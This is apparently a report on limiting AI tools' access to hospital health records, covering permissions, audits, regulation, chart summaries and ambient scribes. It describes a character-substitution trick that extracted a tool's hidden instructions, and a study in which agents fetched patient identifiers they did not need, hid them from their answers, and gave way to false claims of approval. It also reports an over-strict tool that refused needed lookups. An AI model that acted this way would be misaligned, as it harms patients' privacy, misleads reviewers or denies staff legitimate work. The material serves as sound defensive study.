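A scope specifies types of entry and operations, so several limits that matter clinically are beyond it:

- Purpose. A token for reading laboratory results works equally well for treatment and for marketing.
- Dose. Permission to create a MedicationRequest covers 500 mg of metformin and 5,000 mg.
- Volume. Permission to create an appointment covers one booking and 10,000.
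- Detail within an entry. A scope generally can't remove names or addresses that the task doesn't need.

Wei and Xiong explain how such limits are lost between systems. A policy might allow someone to send one particular summary to Alice, but the credential issued under it allows sending mail, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. In a clinic, the policy might be "renew this patient's metformin at the current dose", but the scope becomes `MedicationRequest.c`, so a request for any dose passes every check.

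The missing limits have to go into a gateway, a program between the agent and the EHR that examines the content of each request. It can compare a proposed dose with the current prescription and reject any difference. Limits on volume are harder to enforce because the gateway must remember earlier requests, and existing authorisation engines judge each request separately, according to the five-plane paper. Limits on individual agents also don't limit the task as a whole. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents allowed one purchase each can make two between them. Surapani and colleagues list such combined limits among the field's main unsolved problems. Combined limits matter most once a tool commits transactions without review.

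Purpose may be the hardest limit to automate. Software can require an open chart and a stated task, but it can't verify that the user has a good reason for asking. Hospitals already review access logs to address this problem among staff, and the same approach works for AI tools if the logs are good enough.

### Audit logs and Duke's security review

Surapani and colleagues set three conditions for an agent's important actions: each action can be traced to a person, it stays within what that person delegated, and someone can contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. If a tool used a shared account, many logs would fail the first condition because they would show that "the AI tool" opened a chart but not who asked it to.

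A useful log entry includes the user, the tool, the patient, the function called, the data returned or changed, and the server's decision. For a draft, it should also show who accepted it and what they changed. The log should be stored where the tool can't alter it, since a faulty or compromised tool could otherwise erase the evidence.

Yeh and colleagues report that Duke's Health Information Security Office reviewed Scout, Duke's chart-search tool, from January to April 2026, while a limited group was already using it. The reviewers wanted to know whether patient information could leave Duke or cross from one patient to another, and whether users could get the model to produce harmful content. They tried to extract data across patients and failed. Microsoft's monitoring software detected their attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

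The review also produced four findings, which the Scout team resolved before the wider launch:

- An early standalone version of Scout relied on the EHR to decide which patients a user could see and did not enforce record-level access itself.
- A trick with substituted characters could extract more of Scout's hidden instructions than the developers intended.
- One access group had grown beyond 500 users, so Duke needed a more scalable way to review periodically who should still have access.
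- Nobody could verify the audit log independently. The team began sending prompts and responses to a protected index in Splunk, the log-analysis system that Duke uses.

Two of these findings concern ordinary administration, and testing the model alone would have missed them. The first finding is the most serious for anyone building a similar tool. A tool inside the EHR can reasonably rely on the EHR's access rules, but a standalone application can lose that protection unless it repeats the check.

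Duke's security office approved Scout on April 3, and its compliance office and clinical algorithms committee approved it on April 27. This was an internal review of a read-only tool, reported by the team that built it. A tool with write access would need further tests, such as attempts to create an active order or change the wrong patient's record.

### How record vendors open or restrict writing

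The hospital can only grant permissions that its EHR vendor has made available. Vendors do this through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program request data or actions from another. Epic, one of the largest US vendors, had over 800 public APIs and more than 110 proprietary and bulk-data ones in its self-service catalogue, according to its *Conference Summary*. These totals don't show how many of the APIs can write to the record. Epic also says that the interfaces on its public developer site are a subset of the technology it offers, and that others are available on different terms.

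Some AI companies have started by letting their tools read records. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced connections in September 2026 that let clinicians query patient charts from ChatGPT for Healthcare.

Epic's Connectors, launched on October 21, 2026, let Epic's own AI agents retrieve information and perform tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*, 2026). They also work with agents that hospitals build in Agent Factory, Epic's tool for creating and monitoring agents (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*, 2026). Connectors don't in themselves give an outside tool write access to the record. But an agent with few permissions inside Epic could have many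 in the application it connects to, so the hospital has to set limits in both Epic and that application.

Epic plans to support both incoming and outgoing MCP connections in 2027. Incoming connections would let outside agents use functions in Epic. Antonia Papajani, who leads Epic's third-party relations, said at a conference session in November that the company would build both types at the same time (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). She gave no release month and did not specify which functions Epic would offer, so a hospital can't yet plan a tier 3 or tier 4 tool around incoming connections.

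Brendan Keeler, who leads interoperability work at the consultancy HTD Health, argued in the same session that "MCP is just an API" and could use only what the EHR makes accessible. If Epic offers no function for creating a pended order, an MCP connection won't add one. Developers had complained to the news outlet STAT that they struggled to get access or help from Epic. Seth Howard, who heads research and development at Epic, replied that patients and health systems decide which applications connect to their information. Both points can be true, since a hospital may be free to approve an application that needs a function Epic doesn't offer.

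### Software that operates the screen

When an API lacks a function, developers can use software that signs in to the EHR as a person would, reads the screen, and clicks and types. Older versions, known as robotic process automation, follow a fixed script, while newer AI agents work out where to click from what is on the screen.

This software can do more through the EHR's screens than it could through an API because the screens were designed for staff to do their whole jobs. An API might let a tool read orders but not sign them, while the order screen has a "sign" button. SMART scopes don't apply because the software logs in to an account instead of using a scoped token. The formula above therefore no longer includes the tool's grant, and the effective permission is everything the account can do, reduced only by the task's limits. If those limits are in a prompt, no software enforces them.

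Logs also become less accurate if the software uses a doctor's account, because the EHR attributes every click to the doctor. Howard objected at the conference that direct connections can be faster and cheaper to run than software navigating screens on a virtual machine.

A hospital that still needs screen-operating software can restore some of the limits by giving it a separate account, which also makes the software's actions identifiable in the log. The account's role in the EHR should open only the necessary screens, and it should not allow signing unless the hospital has approved tier 4. However, EHR roles are usually built around human jobs, so even the narrowest suitable role may allow more than the task requires.

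### Where the US rules stand

US rules affect how much access vendors must offer. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification programme for health software, released its HTI-5 final rule on October 26, 2026. The rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC had proposed removing 34.

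The final HTI-5 rule keeps the privacy and security criteria but no longer requires certified software to display "model cards", which describe how a predictive tool was trained and tested (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Hospitals that want this information may now have to ask for it in their contracts.

ONC states in the text of HTI-5, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it intends to prioritise FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions", and it mentions MCP as a standard that could work alongside FHIR. These are plans for future requirements, and HTI-5 itself does not require vendors to open write access. Publication of the rule was scheduled for October 28. Most of it takes effect 60 days after publication, and some parts take effect on January 1, 2027.

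The rules on information blocking matter more for write access. They prohibit EHR developers and healthcare providers, among others, from practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless an exception applies. Keeler, writing as healthapiguy, argues in *HTI-5*, a commentary on the proposed version of HTI-5, that these rules have always covered writing to records. One existing exception includes a condition about outside parties that want to modify records, which would make little sense if the rules covered only reading. Keeler adds that health systems have long exchanged data in both directions, as with laboratory results and electronic prescriptions, and that the legal test is the same whatever technology is used to write the data.

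The proposal would have made part of this explicit by defining "access" and "use" to include automated and agentic systems. Keeler reads this to mean that a vendor that lets a person view or write data could not refuse software acting for that person merely because it is software. The vendor could still refuse under another exception, such as on security grounds. Keeler has a commercial interest because HTD Health advises companies on these rules, but the law firm McDermott also concluded, in *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions*, that the proposal would leave fewer grounds for denying requests.

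ONC did not finalise these changes. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors and had raised concerns about the changes, welcomed the decision to allow more time. The existing information-blocking rules and their exceptions remain in force. Keeler notes that ONC had already taken a similar position on automated access in an FAQ. A hospital whose vendor blocks a tool can point to that guidance, but it can't yet cite a regulation that names AI agents.

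## Reading patient records within limits

### Tier 0 and pasted patient details

Patient details reach a tier 0 tool only when users put them there. Suppose a doctor asks a drug reference assistant about metformin in kidney disease and finds the answer too general. The doctor pastes in the patient's last clinic letter, with the name and date of birth at the top, and asks again. The company that runs the assistant now holds PHI, even though no software has malfunctioned.

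A US hospital that lets an outside company handle PHI normally needs a business associate agreement, a contract that commits the company to protecting the information. Tools that staff find for themselves usually aren't covered by one. If a doctor pastes patient information into such a tool, the hospital may never learn of it, because the EHR may log only that the doctor opened the chart.

If the tier 0 tool is good, staff have less reason to paste patient data. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a plugin that searches nine official public sources, including the research index PubMed and the drug-label site DailyMed. A doctor could use it to check the current metformin label without mentioning a patient. But answering a question such as "Does this patient qualify for the trial?" requires facts from the chart. Even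 with the name left out, a rare diagnosis or an exact date can identify the patient.

A hospital can also give staff an approved AI tool to paste patient data into. Stanford launched SecureGPT in January 2024 inside its own secure cloud, and Shah and colleagues report that it grew to offer 18 models from five developers. SecureGPT is closer to tier 1 than to tier 0, which excludes tools that receive patient data. It differs from tier 1 in that the user decides what the model reads by copying it in, and the model can't open a second chart or fetch an old note.

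Shah and colleagues list pre-visit chart review, discharge summaries and quality reporting among the tasks for which manual copying was impractical. A doctor first had to find the relevant notes, which is much of the work of summarising, and the summary couldn't include anything the doctor had missed. ChatEHR loaded the record automatically, which removed that step.

### Four limits on a reading tool

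Once a tool can fetch data for itself, the hospital has to set the limits that copying used to impose.

| Limit | Narrow setting | Wide setting | What the narrow setting can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | The chart that is open | Everyone on a ward or list | The tool can't screen a group |
| Types of entry | Laboratory results and medicines | All entries, including notes from other hospitals | Facts that appear only in notes are missing |
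| Time | The last 30 days | The whole record | Old diagnoses and reactions are missing |
| Identifiers | None | Name, date of birth, address, insurance number | The tool can't confirm who someone is |

Duke's Scout, which handles one patient at a time, kept no memory between tasks during the period that Yeh and colleagues studied, so details from one chart could not carry over into the next patient's answer. Other tasks require many charts. One of Stanford's automations looks for inpatients who could move to a unit for less severe cases, which spares staff from reviewing about 120 charts a day. Such software often runs without a signed-in user, so no user's access rights restrict it. The hospital should supply the list of patients instead of letting the tool search for them.

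Users of Stanford's ChatEHR choose the data sources and time range before asking their first question. In about a third of sessions they used every available type of entry, and in over half they included records from other organisations. Leaving the choice to users is therefore a weak limit, although wide access sometimes helps. One pilot user described a lymph node biopsy that was still undiagnosed after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, and a specialist review then reached a definite diagnosis. This is one anecdote that the developers chose to publish, but a tool restricted to Stanford's own notes would have missed the earlier diagnosis.

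**Time.** Scout originally let users search the whole record. Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced that option with a two-year window. The median task over the whole record had cost $1.51 in model charges, against $0.13 for a 30-day window. Users probably searched the whole record for harder questions, which would explain part of the difference. Two years is enough to show a trend in A1c results, but it would exclude a ten-year-old note about a severe drug reaction. The time limit should therefore not apply to safety-critical lists, such as allergies.

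An AI tool has to open the right patient's record, but its language model usually doesn't need the patient's name. The program between the model and the EHR can hold the patient identifier and pass only the results to the model. This works well for laboratory values but badly for free text, because names and phone numbers appear in clinic notes.

### The minimum necessary standard

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, generally requires hospitals and insurers to limit their use and disclosure of protected health information to the minimum needed for the purpose. Under this "minimum necessary" standard, a billing tool that needs only a procedure code and a date should not receive psychiatric notes.

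Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) explain in *Accessed, never disclosed* that the standard exempts treatment. Organisations also generally apply it by setting a level of access for each job role rather than reviewing each request. A tool that helps a doctor treat a patient may therefore read more than it needs without breaching the standard.

A hospital can still hold software to a stricter rule. Lee and colleagues propose that an agent should look up PHI only when the task requires it, even if its permissions would allow more. They present this as a policy an institution might adopt, not as a legal test. The practical reason for the rule is that a doctor who opens a chart tends to look for a few things, whereas an agent can call every tool it has in seconds and do so again for each request.

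### Silent access to identifiers

Lee and colleagues tested whether agents follow the stricter rule. They looked for "silent access", in which an agent retrieves identifiers it doesn't need but leaves them out of its answer, so someone who reads only the answer will not notice.

Researchers generated 100 synthetic patient records and replaced the identifiers with unique false values that software could trace. Each agent had three tools. One returned clinical information and another laboratory results, both without identifiers. The third returned ten identifying fields, including name, address and social security number, and was restricted in its description to tasks that required them.

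Five of the nine tasks were clinical, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, and needed no identifiers. The other four, such as confirming a date of birth, required them. In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, and the test system recorded the calls. The model then wrote its answer from the data it received, and a scanner searched the answer for the false identifiers.

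The system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, came in four versions:

- an instruction to gather everything with every tool, included as a worst case;
- an ordinary clinical prompt with no privacy instruction;
- an instruction to access identifiers only when strictly necessary;
- an institutional policy, informed by the minimum necessary standard, that named the identifier tool as restricted.

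The user's request also came in seven versions, one plain and six that added pressure or misleading claims, such as a false assurance that the access had been approved. Each full set had 22,000 trials. Three models completed five sets each, with different wordings, and two completed one each, for a total of 374,000 trials.

The table shows results for the five clinical tasks in the original wording. The first two columns of figures pool the last three prompts and leave out the worst case.

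| Model | Trials with a needless lookup | Trials with silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case prompt raised the share of trials with needless lookups to between 13.8% and 96.9% in the first three models and to 20.9% in GPT-5.5, while Claude Opus 4.8 still made none. A developer who writes "collect all available information first" in a prompt to get thorough answers may therefore cause a lot of unnecessary access.

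Most of the needless access in the table came from the misleading requests. With plain requests, the first three models looked up identifiers needlessly in only 0.3% to 1.3% of trials, and none of this access was silent under the two stricter prompts. All the remaining silent access under the strictest policy came from requests in which the user tried to override the policy or falsely claimed approval. The percentages are therefore a better measure of how well each model resists misleading requests than of how often a typical doctor's question would cause a problem. Still, some hurried staff will, without meaning harm, phrase a request in a way that pushes a model past its instructions.

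A reviewer who read only the answers would have missed much of this access, because under the strictest policy, between 48% and 93% of the needless lookups by the first three models left no identifier in the final text. A hospital that tests a tool by reviewing sample answers should also compare the tool calls with what each task required.

The extra data didn't clearly improve the answers. Another language model scored them for completeness on a four-point scale, and the average scores were about the same with and without the identifiers. Two scoring models agreed only moderately with each other, so a small benefit remains possible.

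The experiment was simpler than hospital practice. Its tools responded to every request, its clinical data contained no free-text notes, and the investigators decided which tasks needed identifiers without asking clinicians to check. They ran the models in May and June 2026, with settings that differed between models. The ranking is therefore a poor reason to choose one model over another, but a hospital could repeat the method on any model it plans to use.

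### A check before each tool call

Instructions reduced needless lookups but did not eliminate them, so Lee and colleagues also tested checks that run after a model requests a tool and before the tool returns data. They ran three different checks on the same 5,188 identifier lookups, which DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy. Of these lookups, 1,356 were needless because they were for clinical tasks, and the other 3,832 were for tasks that required identifiers.

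| Who decides | Needless lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reviewing its own request | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, as a second model | 0% | 0.6% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

This part of the study covered five wordings and five of the seven kinds of request. Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.72% of the clinical trials. The self-review cut the rate to 0.02%, and the other two checks eliminated silent access.

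These results are close to a best case. Both models received the criterion the investigators had used to label the tasks, and the fixed rule used the labels, so it could not make a mistake. In a clinic, someone has to write the criterion first, and some requests will fit it badly. Lee and colleagues also didn't test hidden instructions in documents or an agent that retries after a refusal.

The fixed rule is still the one to try first. If a doctor starts a task by clicking "Stage kidney disease", the click identifies the task type, so the software can leave the identifier tool off the list. Only free-text requests need a second model to judge whether the task requires that tool. This check adds a model call to every lookup and, if another company runs the second model, means another organisation handles the request.

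Strict limits also blocked necessary access. When told to use identifiers only when strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups in the identifier tasks, but it failed to make 15.4% of the required ones. A receptionist who asks such a tool to confirm a caller's date of birth might get no answer in about one case in seven. The receptionist would then open the chart by hand or find a phrasing that gets past the limit. Lee and colleagues recommend letting users override a refusal if they state a reason and the system logs it, since a block that can't be overridden encourages workarounds. A hospital should therefore count both unnecessary lookups and failures to make required ones.

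### How a wrong summary causes harm

A tool that reads only the records it should can still misreport them. Suppose a summary presents a kidney test result from two years ago as current. The doctor has no reason to doubt it and raises the patient's metformin dose. The patient may now be taking too much, even though the tool stayed within its permissions and changed nothing in the record.

Shah and colleagues estimated how often ChatEHR makes errors in real use. They took a 10% sample of conversations from September to December 2025, split its 719 summaries into separate claims, and compared each claim with the patient's record. The average summary contained 0.73 claims with no support in the record (hallucinations) and 1.60 claims that contradicted it (inaccuracies). Half the summaries had no more than one such claim. An earlier sample of 447 summaries from the July pilot had nearly the same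 averages.

The kinds of error matter as much as the number. Manual review of the pilot sample found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values or vital signs, and actions attributed to the wrong person. Some summaries also got the overall plan wrong, for example by describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. All of these errors can look plausible to a doctor who hasn't read the notes.

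Quality also varied with the task. In two early Stanford pilots, clinicians judged two-thirds of the pre-visit summaries for an ear, nose and throat clinic to be usable, but only one-eighth of the shift summaries for nurses. The nursing tool read data from a single shift, so a short time window did not guarantee a good summary.

Shah and colleagues say such tools carry a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking. ChatEHR users are told in a training video to verify answers before relying on them. User ratings are a poor substitute for checking because only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and users are unlikely to complain about a convincing error.

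Even rare errors matter when a tool is widely used. Epic's chart-summary feature was running more than 16 million times a month by February 2026, according to The State of AI, which cites the trade outlet Healthcare Dive. ChatEHR's error rates don't apply to Epic's product, but at that volume, a serious mistake in one of every 10,000 summaries would mean more than 1,600 flawed summaries a month.

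### What the Scout trial measured

The best evidence that clinicians can use a reading tool well comes from Duke. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues recruited 20 clinicians and other clinical staff in seven specialties. Each reviewed ten real charts of patients they didn't know and filled in a structured form, such as a summary for a tumour board, where specialists discuss cancer cases. Participants were randomly assigned to use Scout for the first five charts and the EHR alone for the rest, or the reverse, so each served as their own comparison.

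The average time per case fell 37.6%, from 9.67 minutes to 6.03. The times included writing the request and waiting for the answer, and participants had instructions to verify their work. They also reported less mental effort, but their frustration didn't change significantly.

Senior physicians then scored the completed forms from 0 to 10 without knowing who had used Scout. The trial tested for noninferiority, meaning that Scout's forms scored no more than half a point worse, a margin set in advance. Scout met this standard on all three measures. Its forms scored 0.20 points higher for accuracy, 0.05 for relevance and 0.84 for completeness, but only the difference in completeness was clearly more than chance.

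These scores measure people working with Scout, not Scout alone. The participants knew they were in a study and had been told to check the output, so a busy clinic might see larger time savings and more errors. The trial was small, Scout's developers ran it at their own institution, and the physician who scored each form had also written the task.

Participants rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout, but the evaluators did not. Gao and colleagues suggest that people who search the chart themselves become familiar with it and so feel more confident in the result. Scout users' lower confidence may be useful if it leads them to check its output, which they can do quickly because Scout links to its sources.

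Gao and colleagues also used a language model to split Scout's outputs for five patients into 187 claims and compare them with the charts. The model marked 170 claims as supported and 17 as unsupported. Human reviewers agreed on all 170 but found that 11 of the other 17 were also supported. Of the remaining six, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The other four, about 2% of the total, had faults such as outdated information or a symptom in the wrong category. The reviewers found no claim that Scout had made up entirely.

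ChatEHR's true error rate may be lower than the estimate. The ChatEHR and Duke teams both adapted the same automated method, VeriFact, and nearly two-thirds of the errors it flagged at Duke were false alarms. However, five patients are too few to calculate a correction.

Neither figure covers omissions, because a method that checks each claim in a summary can't detect a missing one. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, every sentence in it may still be correct. Gao and colleagues list omissions among the errors that need further study. A hospital can test for them by listing what a good summary of certain charts must contain before it runs the tool, then checking the tool's summaries against that list.

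### ChatGPT's read-only link to Epic

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between Epic and ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for hospitals. A clinician can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit, and ChatGPT answers from the chart and points to the supporting entries. This works in ChatGPT or, if the hospital has set it up, inside Epic. Individual accounts can't use the connection. The seven launch partners include Cedars-Sinai, HCA Healthcare and UCSF.

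OpenAI's help page *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes limits that place the tool at tier 1. The plugin can read notes, medicines, conditions, visits and laboratory results, but it can't update records, place orders or message patients. Each user signs in with their own Epic account, and Epic's restrictions on which charts that person may open still apply. This avoids the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own wider access on behalf of someone who lacks it.

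The connection can reach more patients' records than Scout can. Users can name a patient in the question, by full name or record number, so it can reach any chart the user is allowed to open. A hospital doctor may have access to thousands of records, and a mistyped number could bring up the wrong one.

Read-only access to Epic doesn't make the whole workspace read-only. OpenAI offers plugins for Slack, Google Drive and other business software in the same product. Before enabling them alongside Epic, a hospital should test whether chart text can end up in a message or shared file. OpenAI warns that the hospital's business associate agreement doesn't necessarily cover an enabled plugin.

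OpenAI reports that physicians evaluated its product's answers in 27 clinical uses, such as medication review and handover summaries, and that 99.1% of 4,363 ratings were "safe", leaving about 39 that were not. OpenAI ran the evaluation itself, and a safe answer may still be incomplete. A separate result, that over 93% of answers had good or better accuracy, applies to public data sources, not patient charts.

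UCSF Health is the pilot partner, and its chief executive, Suresh Gunasekaran, said in the announcement that frontline teams would validate the tool in practice. The help page recommends starting with a non-production copy of Epic and synthetic records. MarketScale's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Healthcare is getting wired into Epic* (2026), a trade article addressed to hospital technology chiefs, suggests what they should ask for:

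- an exact account of how Epic's permissions apply, including emergency access, which lets staff open a restricted chart in a crisis;
- audit logs that staff can realistically review at the volume the tool will create;
- two initial uses, each with targets for time saved and error rates set before the wider launch.

Some hospitals may not want chart text to leave their servers. Griot, a researcher at the Université catholique de Louvain, describes a chatbot that a European university hospital runs on its own premises inside Epic, using the Qwen3-235B model. Local hosting means one fewer outside company is involved, but the hospital still has to check the model's answers for errors and decide which charts it may read.

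MarketScale also warns about copying text out of the tool. If a doctor pastes ChatGPT's summary into a visit note, nothing marks the text as AI-written or prompts anyone to check it unless the hospital has planned for tier 2.

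## Letting a tool draft text for a clinician to accept

Because a person has to accept every tier 2 draft, the risk depends on how often drafts contain errors and how many of those errors the reviewer catches.

### From source to record

| Draft | What the tool reads | Where the draft waits | Who accepts it | What becomes part of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note | A recording of the conversation and sometimes part of the chart | The scribe application or an unsigned note in the EHR | The clinician who saw the patient | The signed note |
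| Reply to a patient | The patient's message and part of the chart | The clinician's inbox in the EHR | The clinician who sends it | The sent message |
| Discharge summary | Notes, results and medicines from the hospital stay | An unsigned document in the EHR | The clinician discharging the patient | The signed summary, which later clinicians rely on |

In the diabetes visit, the doctor would tell the patient about the recording and start an ambient scribe. The software transcribes what they say, and a language model sorts the transcript into the sections of a note. The doctor then corrects the draft and signs it. NHS England's staff guidance, *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, suggests telling patients that the clinic will delete the recording once the clinician has checked the notes. Deletion protects privacy, but a hospital that wants to audit notes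 against recordings has to take a sample before deleting them.

If the scribe isn't connected to the EHR, the clinician has to copy the note into it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* calls integration essential, partly because copying can introduce errors and the note can end up in the wrong patient's record.

Stanford Medicine Children's Health piloted an Epic tool that drafts replies from patients' messages and charts, which Arnett describes in a trade magazine.

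Discharge summaries draw on more material than visit notes. The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator, describes a product that fills in a template from the electronic record or transcripts for a clinician to edit. The result is harder to check than a visit note. A doctor can compare a visit note with a conversation from an hour ago, but the doctor who signs a discharge summary may have met the patient only that morning. The draft can also repeat an error from an earlier note, and checking it against the chart may not reveal the error.

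### Trials of ambient note-taking

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from randomised trials of tools that draft visit notes. These trials did not test discharge summaries, so they provide little evidence about tools that write them.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to usual care for two months. Compared with usual care, Nabla cut the time physicians spent writing notes by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The 1.7% reduction with DAX could easily have been due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which may have diluted the effect.

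Both scribes improved scores on a survey of burnout and working conditions by nearly 3 points on a scale of 10 to 50. But burnout was a secondary outcome, and the physicians knew whether they had a scribe. They also reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial of the scribe Abridge with 66 clinicians in Wisconsin. The clinicians started using it in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Documentation time fell by about 22 minutes a day, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Work exhaustion also fell, but the small rise in professional fulfilment was not statistically significant.

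The time saving persisted when the researchers removed the most extreme measurements, but a reduction in work outside scheduled hours did not. Only clinicians willing to use a scribe could join the trial, so reluctant clinicians may benefit less.

The time saved also depends on the product. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 clinicians tried two scribes in turn. One saved 3.2 minutes a day more than the other, but there was no meaningful difference in after-hours work. Burnout fell with both, but no group worked without AI, so it is unclear how much of that fall the scribes caused.

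Larger non-randomised studies found similar savings. Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours than expected from the comparison group. They also saw half an extra patient a week, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author, said such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout seen in earlier studies.

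*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, found one of the largest reported falls in burnout. Among those in outpatient clinics, it dropped from 51.9% to 38.8% in 30 days. Enthusiasm for a new tool could explain some of this. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review with 13 studies of ambient documentation, rates the evidence on burnout as limited and the evidence on time as low in certainty. Given its estimates, a new deployment might improve neither.

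A hospital should therefore plan for perhaps 15 to 20 minutes saved a day per regular user, not per licence. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2026), in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*, report that Vanderbilt gave an ambient scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians in January 2025. By the end of March, about half had tried it, and clinicians used it for 20.1% of visit notes.

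The evidence on note quality is mixed. In the Wisconsin trial, professional coders judged how well notes supported the diagnoses on the final bill. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, against 5.94 for notes written without it. But HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* describes a Veterans Health Administration comparison in which notes from 11 AI scribes scored lower than notes from 18 human note-takers. Both groups worked from recordings of the same five cases, and the 30 raters did not know who or what had written each note. The human note-takers may have had more time than a doctor has between appointments, so the comparison probably overstates the quality of ordinary human notes.

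### Weaker evidence for drafted replies

In an 11-month study at Stanford Medicine Children's Health, 61 clinicians used the Epic tool. Paediatric clinicians used the drafts for about 13% of messages and obstetric clinicians for about 18%. The paediatric group reported a lower workload and estimated saving 1.2 minutes per message, but their burnout did not change.

A poor draft can take more time than it saves. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI drafts with real replies and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing their own answer. The researchers' own drafting method reduced editing by 26%, according to Patient Care Online (2026). A hospital can check whether drafts save time by timing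 replies to similar kinds of message with and without them.

### How often drafts are wrong

In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians at UC Davis rated AI-drafted notes from their own visits. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the physician would have included, 11.5% contained invented information and 9.3% misused something from the conversation. In 5.3% of drafts, the physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One of the most severe errors was a statement that the patient should continue the current metformin dose. In the diabetes visit, that mistake would make the note contradict the new prescription.

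In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They used AI models to find possible errors and then try to refute them. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one error that the models did not refute. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another sample.

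The errors were concentrated in a few places that a reviewer can check first:

- allergies and medicines;
- the patient's identity, which some notes invented;
- physical examinations, which appeared in notes of telephone calls where no examination could have taken place.

The scribes had no access to a patient record, which might have supplied names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates, the error rate was 24.8%. The share of notes in a sample that contained an error also ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on how strictly the reviewing models judged each possible error. A vendor's error rate therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how it counted errors.

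Ontario found similar problems when it evaluated 20 AI scribes for its list of suppliers. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and nine fabricated information, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. All these figures are for drafts before review.

### What reviewers miss

A 2025 simulation tested whether doctors catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that 20 practising primary care physicians each reviewed 18 drafts. Four contained significant errors: a misspelled drug name, outdated COVID-19 vaccine advice, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

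At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four errors. Even so, 90% said they trusted the tool, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

These figures also imply that, for each error, at least 20% of the physicians edited the draft but left the error in, so editing is weak evidence of a careful review. The simulation was small and involved no real patients, and it doesn't show how often the same physicians would make mistakes in replies they wrote themselves. Errors may also be rarer in practice, which could make reviewers less alert.

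In routine use at UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in drafts and left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. Some of those notes may have needed no changes, since physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. But average editing ranged from 1.9% of words for one physician to 69.3% for another, so a hospital could check the lightest editors' notes against the recordings.

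Clinicians do correct the substance of AI drafts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed drafts from 200 visits and found that edits most often concerned orders, symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. Edits to style were much less common.

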